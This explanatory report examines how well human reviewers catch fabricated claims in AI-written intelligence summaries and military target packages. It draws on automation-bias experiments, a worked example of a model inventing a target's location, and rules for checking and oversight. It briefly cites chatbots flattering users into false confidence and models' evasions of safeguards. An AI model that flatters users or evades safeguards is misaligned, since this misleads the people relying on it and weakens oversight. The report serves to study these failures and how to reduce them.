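The 80 percent figure is probably too pessimistic for a reviewer who has the source reports. Shaw and Nave used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, which the faulty chatbot gave. People working alone also got more than half of their answers wrong, and participants had no document to check. The result seems more relevant to inferences, such as whether the parts on a ship's manifest could belong to a nuclear weapons program, than to details a reviewer can look up, such as whether Report 2 names a street in Lenz.

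### Friend or enemy aircraft

The experiments closest to targeting use images, not text. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to look at the shape of the wings and tail. After answering, they usually received advice from a simulated AI or a simulated human analyst. The advice could be wrong, and participants could change their answer.

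People with almost no background in AI switched their answers after 20 percent of the AI's suggestions. The rate was 25 percent for those with a modest background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. These rates include switches to correct answers, so they measure reliance on AI, not mistakes.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough to check the answer themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 percent of these trials and the public in 9 percent, counting trials in which the AI was right. Based on the researchers' statistical model, the chance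 of following wrong advice was about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public.

This study is the best evidence that military staff can resist bad advice, but it doesn't show why they do. The cadets knew more about AI than the public, but they were also much better at the task. In practice rounds they got 77 percent right, while the public got 52 percent, which is close to guessing. The cadets also took the test three years after the public. Kahn and colleagues think military training helped but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

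It probably also mattered that participants had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research that found this reduces over-reliance. Someone who opens a finished summary of Marek Dovan's file sees the model's version first. A reviewer could avoid this by writing down Dovan's workplace and the date of the last sighting from the reports before reading the summary.

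### What makes people check

In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. Accuracy without the chatbot fell from 46.9 to 32.6 percent. People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72 percent) as without it (75 percent). The limit more clearly affected people who rejected a wrong answer, fewer of whom then found the right one. A hurried reviewer may similarly sense that a claim is odd but have no time to find out what the report contains.

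In a third experiment, some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent in the control group. Targeting staff have a far stronger motive than these participants did, but they lack immediate feedback. They may learn about a fabrication weeks after approving it, or never.

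Experienced reviewers are less likely to accept a wrong AI suggestion, but they still often do. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. An analyst who has followed a military unit for years is therefore a better reviewer than a newcomer, but may still accept a reference to an officer who doesn't exist.

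The radiologists' first ten cases illustrate a more general problem. In a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues quote, Lyell and Coiera found that people made more errors of this kind with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. After a model has summarized 200 files correctly, its reader has good reason to trust it and carries that trust over to the next file.

A warning about the tool as a whole may be too general to help reviewers spot fabrications. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when it was described as "still undergoing testing". The label made almost no difference for the comparison group. These rates combine right and wrong advice, so the warning may have made cadets more cautious without making them better at spotting errors. A warning attached to one claim,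 such as "no report names this colonel", would at least direct the reader to the problem.

*Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had directly tested the common suspicion that polished prose makes readers less vigilant. The nearest evidence from an intelligence field is a small experiment described in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026). Ten professional threat hunters, who search computer networks for intruders, were as likely to accept machine-written threat reports as genuine ones, and labelled most of the fakes true. The sample was too small to establish a rate, and the participants judged whole reports rather than comparing summaries with their sources. Still, the writing style apparently did not reliably help these professionals spot fakes.

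### Citations and highlighted passages

A citation helps a reviewer catch fabrications only if the reviewer opens it, and none of the experiments above recorded how often people did so. Someone who opens one citation in five at random, and recognizes every mismatch, will find only about 20 percent of the false ones. Software can log which cited reports a reviewer opened and for how long, so an agency could measure how often its own reviewers check citations without running an experiment.

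Better tools can make opening the source less tedious. In *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026) built a prototype for lawyers who review summaries of depositions, the transcripts of sworn testimony taken before a trial. Each of their nine transcripts runs to about 3,760 lines. A model extracts the facts from a transcript with page and line numbers. The software compares the summary with that list, highlights passages that lack support and shows the relevant testimony beside them. One summary mentions a "life insurance policy" worth $10 million. The cited testimony supports the amount but does not specify life insurance, so the software marks the citation as insufficient.

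That resembles the weapons purchases added to an otherwise accurate sentence about Dovan, and a reader who checked only the number would miss it. The paper demonstrates a design, but Farzi and colleagues did not test it on lawyers, so nobody knows whether it would raise the share of errors they catch. The design also relies on a model to extract the facts and judge the citations, so it can miss errors, as other detection software does.

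A 2021 experiment by Norkute and colleagues found that highlighting the source text increased legal experts' trust in summaries and reduced their editing time. This could mean either that the experts found the right passage sooner or that they checked less.

*Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the exact paragraph of Report 2 should therefore help, because reading a paragraph is much quicker than searching the holdings. A page of the model's reasoning about why Dovan must be in Lenz gives the reviewer more reasons to believe the claim, but no source to check it against.

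### Why people miss more errors when errors are rare

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people searching images for a target miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. One explanation is that people who seldom find anything stop looking sooner. The effect may be weaker or stronger in reading than in visual search, but Lyell and Coiera's finding about consistently accurate aids suggests a similar pattern.

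This is awkward for anyone who buys a better model. The table uses hypothetical numbers for 1,000 summaries, each with at most one fabrication.

| Model | Summaries with a fabrication | Share reviewers catch | Fabrications that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100 | 70% | 30 |
| Much better | 10 | 40% | 6 |
| Slightly better | 60 | 45% | 33 |

With the much better model, reviewers catch 40 percent of fabrications instead of 70, but only 6 get through instead of 30. With the slightly better model, reviewers relax by more than the model has improved, so more fabrications get through. A better model helps as long as the number of fabrications it makes falls by a larger factor than the share missed rises. The much better model makes a tenth as many, while the share missed only doubles, from 30 to 60 percent.

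The gain can also disappear if staff respond to the much better model by approving more summaries. Sixty fabrications get through if they approve 10,000 summaries instead of 1,000.

Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of errors in everyday work than in experiments. The radiologists received wrong suggestions in 30 percent of cases after the first ten, and the doctors in Pakistan in half. Errors were less frequent in the patient messages, appearing in 4 of 18 drafts, which is close to the share of answers with errors from the best legal research system described earlier. But a reviewer who checked that system's answers claim by claim would find an error in only one or two claims per hundred, and could easily lose concentration.

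Managers could counteract this by planting known false claims in the review queue and immediately telling reviewers whether they had caught them. Reviewers would see errors more often, and managers could measure the detection rate. Targeting would need strict safeguards, because a planted claim left in by mistake would put the agency's own fabrication into a real package. Planting claims in copies of old packages would be safer, but it would work only if reviewers couldn't tell the copies from live packages.

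### When review works

Human review can remove most errors. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. That is far better than the result for patient messages. The errors were common, so reviewers had reason to keep looking. Many were presumably misheard words, which tend to look wrong on the page, unlike a fabricated detail such as an invented colonel.

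Reviewers can also find subtle fabrications when they have the source and are clearly told to look for them. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of simulated patient records. One summary attributed a higher drug dose to worsening diabetes. A clinician who checked the full record found that the dose had gone up because the patient tolerated the drug, and that the repeat blood test had not yet been done. Only the reason was invented, which is hard to notice without opening the record. The equivalent for Dovan would be a summary that correctly reports the move to Lenz but adds that he moved to avoid surveillance.

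The reviewers in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* compared summaries with the original notes and recorded each error by type. They found 11 invented details of follow-up appointments and 15 places where the model had filled in redacted text, in one case with the word "headache". Intelligence reports also contain redactions and inaudible passages, and a reviewer who has the original can immediately see that the words are missing from it.

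Careful comparison found fabrications in both studies, but neither study planted errors, so nobody knows how many the reviewers missed. Both groups were also doing research, with finding errors as their main task, whereas a doctor answering messages is mainly trying to finish them.

Omissions remain difficult even for careful reviewers, who must recognize what is absent instead of correcting what is present, as *For the record* notes.

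### How far this carries over to targeting staff

Reviewers of intelligence summaries are probably also willing to accept plausible wrong advice, since doctors, radiologists, the general public and, less often, cadets all did so in these experiments. The exact rates do not carry over well because reading a target summary differs from every task tested, and some of the differences would raise the rates while others would lower them.

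Targeting staff have some advantages in noticing fabrications. Intelligence analysts learn to ask where a claim comes from, and American rules require endnotes in many of their products. Several people also review each target folder. If three reviewers each missed two-thirds of fabrications independently, only about 30 percent would get past all three. But their misses would not be independent if they all read the same summary without checking the reports, because whatever convinced one would probably convince the others.

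Fabrications are harder for an analyst to notice than for a doctor, who can often tell from medical knowledge that a dose is wrong. Nothing in an analyst's general knowledge would show that a Colonel Brandt was invented. Checking takes longer when a report is restricted or in another language, and people defer to AI more as checking gets harder, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A former senior military official told Washington Technology that pressure to find more targets grows as a conflict continues. The outlet found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI tools affect their users.

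Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that a human in the loop is "not always a meaningful mitigation", because nobody can sift through the thousands of data points behind a model's conclusion. This argument is convincing for a score that ranks targets by combining thousands of signals, but less so for a summary in which every claim cites one or two reports, since a person can read those.

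Based on the patient-message study, it is cautious to start by assuming that a reviewer who reads and approves a draft as one task among many may catch only about a third of its errors. The figure comes from 20 doctors, so it is a rough guess for targeting, but there is even less support for assuming that review catches nearly everything. A reviewer who has the reports open and is told to check each claim should do considerably better, if there is time to read them.

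## Checking a target package against its sources in limited time

Suppose a model drafts a target package on Marek Dovan's new office. The draft contains 40 claims and cites a dozen reports. The reports support all but one of the claims: "Dovan's office is in the two-storey building beside the Lenz post office (Reports 2 and 5)."

Report 2, the account from March 2026, puts Dovan in an office in Lenz but doesn't name a street. Report 5 comes from another source, who spoke on 10 March 2026 about a visit to Lenz the previous August. That source saw Northern Brigade men carrying boxes into the two-storey building beside the post office, but did not mention Dovan. The model combined the two reports and placed Dovan in that building. That may be correct, but nobody has reported it.

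### What exposes the false claim

A reviewer can't detect the false sentence by reading the package for style, because it is as fluent as the others. It also includes a landmark and two citations, so it looks better supported than many of the true claims around it.

A reviewer has to open the cited reports and check whether either one, on its own, places Dovan in the building. Neither does, but a hurried reader could find enough familiar words in either one to approve the claim. Report 2 mentions Dovan, an office and Lenz, while Report 5 mentions the Brigade, the building and the post office.

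Comparing identifiers is quicker. If the agency gives each person a number and indexes its reports by the people they mention, the entry for Report 5 will not include Dovan's number. Software could compare the numbers for all 40 claims in seconds, but it would raise false alarms where the index is incomplete.

Report 5 could not support the claim even if it named Dovan, because its source saw the building in August 2025, before Dovan left the warehouse in Tarsk that autumn. A reviewer who saw only the date of the report, 10 March 2026, would miss this.

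The reviewer can also count the claim's independent origins, the separate sources that each report the whole claim. This claim has two citations but no origins. The claim that Dovan left the warehouse might have five citations but only one origin, if all five reports repeat the same source. A package would be harder to misread if it showed the number of origins beside each claim, not only the citations.

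Asking a chatbot whether the claim is right is a poor substitute for these checks. Defense One (2026) describes a Princeton paper which found that chatbots' flattery gives users a false sense of confidence. If a reviewer suspects that Dovan is in the building, the chatbot may just repeat that suspicion.

### How many claims a reviewer can check

Suppose a target package contains 40 claims, one of them fabricated, and a reviewer needs two minutes to open each cited passage and compare it with the claim. Checking all 40 takes 80 minutes. A reviewer with only 20 minutes can check 10 claims, and if they are chosen at random, the chance of finding the fabrication is 10/40, or 25 percent.

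This assumes that reviewers recognize the mismatch when they open the report. If they notice only four out of five mismatches, the chance falls to 20 percent. If the package contains two fabrications and reviewers recognize every mismatch, the chance of finding at least one is about 44 percent, but the chance of finding both is 6 percent. A clean sample of 10 is therefore weak evidence that a package is sound. Sampling works better for estimating how many fabrications a system produces across hundreds of packages.

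The time available for each target depends on the number of targets and reviewers. One reviewer working for 24 hours without a break would have 86 seconds for each of 1,000 targets, less than it takes to check a single claim. Fifty reviewers working in parallel would have 72 minutes per target.

The pace could be higher. According to GZERO Media (2026), Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson said the Maven targeting platform could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. "Process" may include sorting old targets as well as preparing new packages, so 5,000 is best treated as an upper limit. The table also includes the campaign's reported average of about 340 strikes a day.

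| Targets a day | Reviewers on duty at all times | Time per target | Claims checked | Chance of finding the fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 86 seconds | 0 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 72 minutes | 36 | 90% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 14 minutes | 7 | 18% |
| 340 | 20 | 85 minutes | 40 | 100% |

Keeping 50 reviewers on duty around the clock takes 150 people working eight-hour shifts, not counting cover for days off. That is a lot of trained staff with the right clearances, but not impossible for a command running a major air campaign. At the average pace, 60 people could check every claim.

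Two minutes is probably optimistic for many claims. A report in another language might take ten minutes, and one in a restricted compartment might take a day. But staff can check preplanned targets long before a war begins. If only four of the 40 claims are likely to have changed since then, rechecking them at two minutes each takes eight minutes. For 1,000 targets, that is about 133 hours, or 17 eight-hour shifts.

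### Checking the most dangerous claims first

Some errors matter much more than others. If a package gives the wrong year for Dovan's promotion, the strike still hits the intended building. But a strike depends directly on claims about the target's identity and location, the site's current use, the presence of civilians and the date of the last observation.

Suppose 10 of the 40 claims concern these subjects. Checking those 10 takes the same 20 minutes as checking 10 at random. If a fabrication is equally likely to be anywhere in the package, the chance of finding one is also the same, but any fabrication that gets through will be about other subjects.

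The table shows the expected results for 1,000 packages with one fabrication each, assuming reviewers recognize 80 percent of the false claims they check. About 250 of the fabrications would be in the critical claims.

| Claims checked | Time per package | Fabrications found | Critical fabrications missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 at random | 20 minutes | 200 | 200 |
| The 10 critical claims | 20 minutes | 200 | 50 |
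| All 40 | 80 minutes | 800 | 50 |

Checking the critical claims first reduces missed critical fabrications by three-quarters and takes no extra time. The false claim about the building in Lenz concerns location, so a reviewer using this order would certainly check it.

The other 30 claims still matter because they may give the reason for attacking the target. An invented weapons purchase can move Dovan up the target list even if his name and address are correct. A reviewer with 72 minutes should therefore continue after the first 10 claims, especially if one of them was false, since errors tend to cluster.

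Checking a package's claims against its sources won't reveal what the package omits. The reviewer should therefore also ask a fixed set of questions, such as who else uses the building and when someone last looked, and treat a missing answer as a failed check.

### What the software has to provide

The two-minute estimate depends on each claim linking to the exact passage that supports it. If a reviewer has to search a five-page report instead, each check might take six minutes, and the whole package would take four hours.

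Such links can mislead when they show too little. In the Lenz example, the software might highlight "an office in Lenz" in Report 2 and "the two-storey building" in Report 5, which would make the false claim look as if two reports confirmed it. The software should show the surrounding paragraph and the source's reliability, and test whether each passage alone supports the whole claim. If two reports each supply part of a claim, the package should present the claim as an inference and name the analyst who drew it.

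The software should keep the dates beside the claim. For Report 5, it would show "seen August 2025, reported 10 March 2026". If the database stores only the date of entry, the software should show "date of observation unknown".

Machine-written text also needs a mark that survives reformatting. A coloured background or a note in the file's properties would probably have disappeared when the analyst in the cargo-ship case used AI to reformat the finding.

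A statistical watermark is harder to remove by accident. A secret key divides the model's vocabulary into two halves at each step, and the software nudges the model towards one of them. Ordinary text takes about half of its tokens from the favoured half. A detector with the key counts the favoured tokens, *g*, among all the tokens, *T*, and calculates

z = (*g* − *T*/2) / (√*T*/2)

If 75 percent of the tokens in watermarked text come from the favoured half, a passage of 200 tokens scores about 7.1, which ordinary text would almost never reach by chance. A single claim of 20 tokens scores only 2.2. About 2 percent of human-written sentences of that length would score as high, so the detector would wrongly mark about one claim in a package of 40 human-written ones. If a second model without the watermark rewrites the text, most of the signal disappears, so this method could also have failed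 in the cargo-ship case.

Marking the claims that a person has checked would be safer. The system could store each claim with its source passage and the name of the reviewer who compared them, and produce the formatted report from those records. If someone pasted the text into another program, the marks would be lost and every claim would look unchecked, which would cause extra work instead of false confidence. The marks would be worthless if reviewers could approve all 40 claims with one click, or if someone could edit a claim after approval and keep its mark.

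The package also needs a visible "no report found" wherever the reports leave a question unanswered. For Dovan, the entry should be "Building in Lenz: no report found". Otherwise, a model filling in a standard form may invent an answer for the blank field. An editor might delete the entry because it looks like unfinished work, so the software should block any package with that field missing.

The wording can be dangerous too, because a tired reader may take "Civilians: no report found" to mean that there are no civilians. "Nobody has reported checking for civilians" is longer but much harder to misunderstand.

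### Rules in force and proposed

No public American rule requires all of these features. CNN's sources described a lack of joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in targeting. The intelligence directives require citations in finished products, but a citation to a whole report does not show which passage supports which claim. The standard for documenting AI use covers only open-source work.

The Pentagon adopted general ethical principles for AI in February 2020 and published a plan in 2022 with 64 lines of effort for putting them into practice, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report to Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal audit agency. A central office issues guidance, but the military services and defence agencies carry out most of the work. By February 2026 the department had reported 378 uses of AI.

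Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports from the same audit that the central office and the council meant to coordinate this work had lapses. Most of the office's responsible AI posts were unfilled, and its officials acknowledged that the department's responsible AI council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. They blamed other priorities, including work on a generative AI toolkit. During the gap, Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating work from the 2022 plan. That may have contributed to the lack of joint guidelines, although the auditors did not examine the cargo-ship report.

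The auditors also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use each. In four cases, respondents said that no requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI. In three, they were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The ten selected cases can't represent all 378, and they may not include a tool for summarizing intelligence. But continuous monitoring is the obvious way to notice that a summarizer has started inventing more names after an update.

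GAO recommended that the office address its workforce needs and define the council's roles and how often it meets, and the Pentagon agreed to both. These changes would make it easier to write a common rule for checking AI summaries, but would not create one. The department's January 2026 strategy redefined responsible AI to require models whose usage policies don't restrict lawful military applications, which does not affect how accurate their summaries are.

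A Senate bill from October 2026, proposed by the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, would regulate the companies that supply the models. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the defense secretary would have 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more. These companies would have to disclose security practices, past evasions of safeguards and other worrying behaviour by their models, and certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate. They would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours, and a material vulnerability or worrying conduct within seven days.

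These duties would help the Pentagon learn about a fault that affects a model wherever it is used, but they would do little about one invented building in a Lenz package. A company may never see what its model writes on a classified network, and a single false sentence may not count as material. Only the agency can compare that sentence with its reports, so the most important rule here would have to apply to the agency's own staff.

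### Whether review is enough

Some researchers think better review would not be a sufficient safeguard. Cummings, in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, calls for a ban on using generative AI to control, direct or guide any weapon until researchers can model and predict its hallucinations. The ban would cover any influence on how a weapon is directed, which arguably includes a model's summary in a target package.

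Cummings, an engineering researcher at George Mason University, argues that nobody can judge a system's risk without knowing when it will fail. Cummings's paper cites a study in which news summaries had a hallucination rate of 27.6 percent even with retrieval. That figure comes from older models and shouldn't be applied to current ones. The argument about predictability is stronger, because even when a model's error rate is very low, an analyst has no warning of which package will contain the error.

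Checking every claim partly answers this objection, because a reviewer who opens every cited passage doesn't need to predict where the fabrication is. But the check works only for questions that the reports can settle. Cummings gives the example of an Iraqi plant in the 1991 Gulf War that had a sign in English calling it a baby milk factory. The United States bombed the plant, saying that the sign was a ruse and that the plant made biological weapons. People still dispute whether it was a legitimate target, and a summary could have cited every report about the plant correctly without settling that question.

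Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that nobody can sift through thousands of data points, and the arithmetic supports this for some systems. If a ranking drew on 3,000 data points, checking them at two minutes each would take 100 hours. Checking a package of 40 cited claims at the same rate would take 80 minutes. An agency could therefore let a model draft the package but not accept an unexplained score as evidence in it.

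Captain Timothy Hawkins, a Central Command spokesman, told Bloomberg that the AI tools used in the Iran campaign help "make smarter decisions faster" but don't make targeting decisions or replace humans, according to Slashdot's *Iran War Provides a Large-Scale Test For AI-Assisted Warfare*. Military officials fear falling behind China or another adversary that can choose targets and move forces more quickly, The Jerusalem Post reports, citing CNN.

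The officials' case is strongest where there is too much data. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reports that AI tools flagged potential targets by sifting satellite and signals data far faster than any person could. According to GZERO Media, more than 179 data feeds flow into Maven. An analyst who can read only a few of them may miss the one that contradicts the rest. The overlooked note about the school in Minab is an example, and The Decoder describes AI as the intended remedy for such gaps.

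If a model searching for evidence against a target returns an irrelevant note, a reviewer loses two minutes reading it, but if the model invents a location in a summary, the error stays in the package until somebody catches it. An agency could get much of the benefit of wider data by having the model look for reports that contradict each critical claim and show them to the reviewer in their original wording. The search could still miss a report, so an empty result would not prove the claim right.

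No published figures show whether AI has reduced the share of wrong targets. Military Times reports that a central question in the inquiries into the Minab strike was whether a human had verified the target, and that those asking were still waiting for an official explanation. An agency that recorded each check could answer that question quickly and compare the error rates of packages prepared with and without AI.

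An analyst can check a model's draft of a target package in full and still finish sooner than by writing it by hand. Suppose an analyst needs four hours to write a package by hand and a model drafts one in five minutes. If a full check takes 80 minutes, the analyst can finish almost three packages in four hours, with every claim traced to its source. Without the check, the analyst could approve 48. Manson's account for GZERO Media suggests that practice is moving away from full checks, with commanders still making the final call but less able to verify what they are told.
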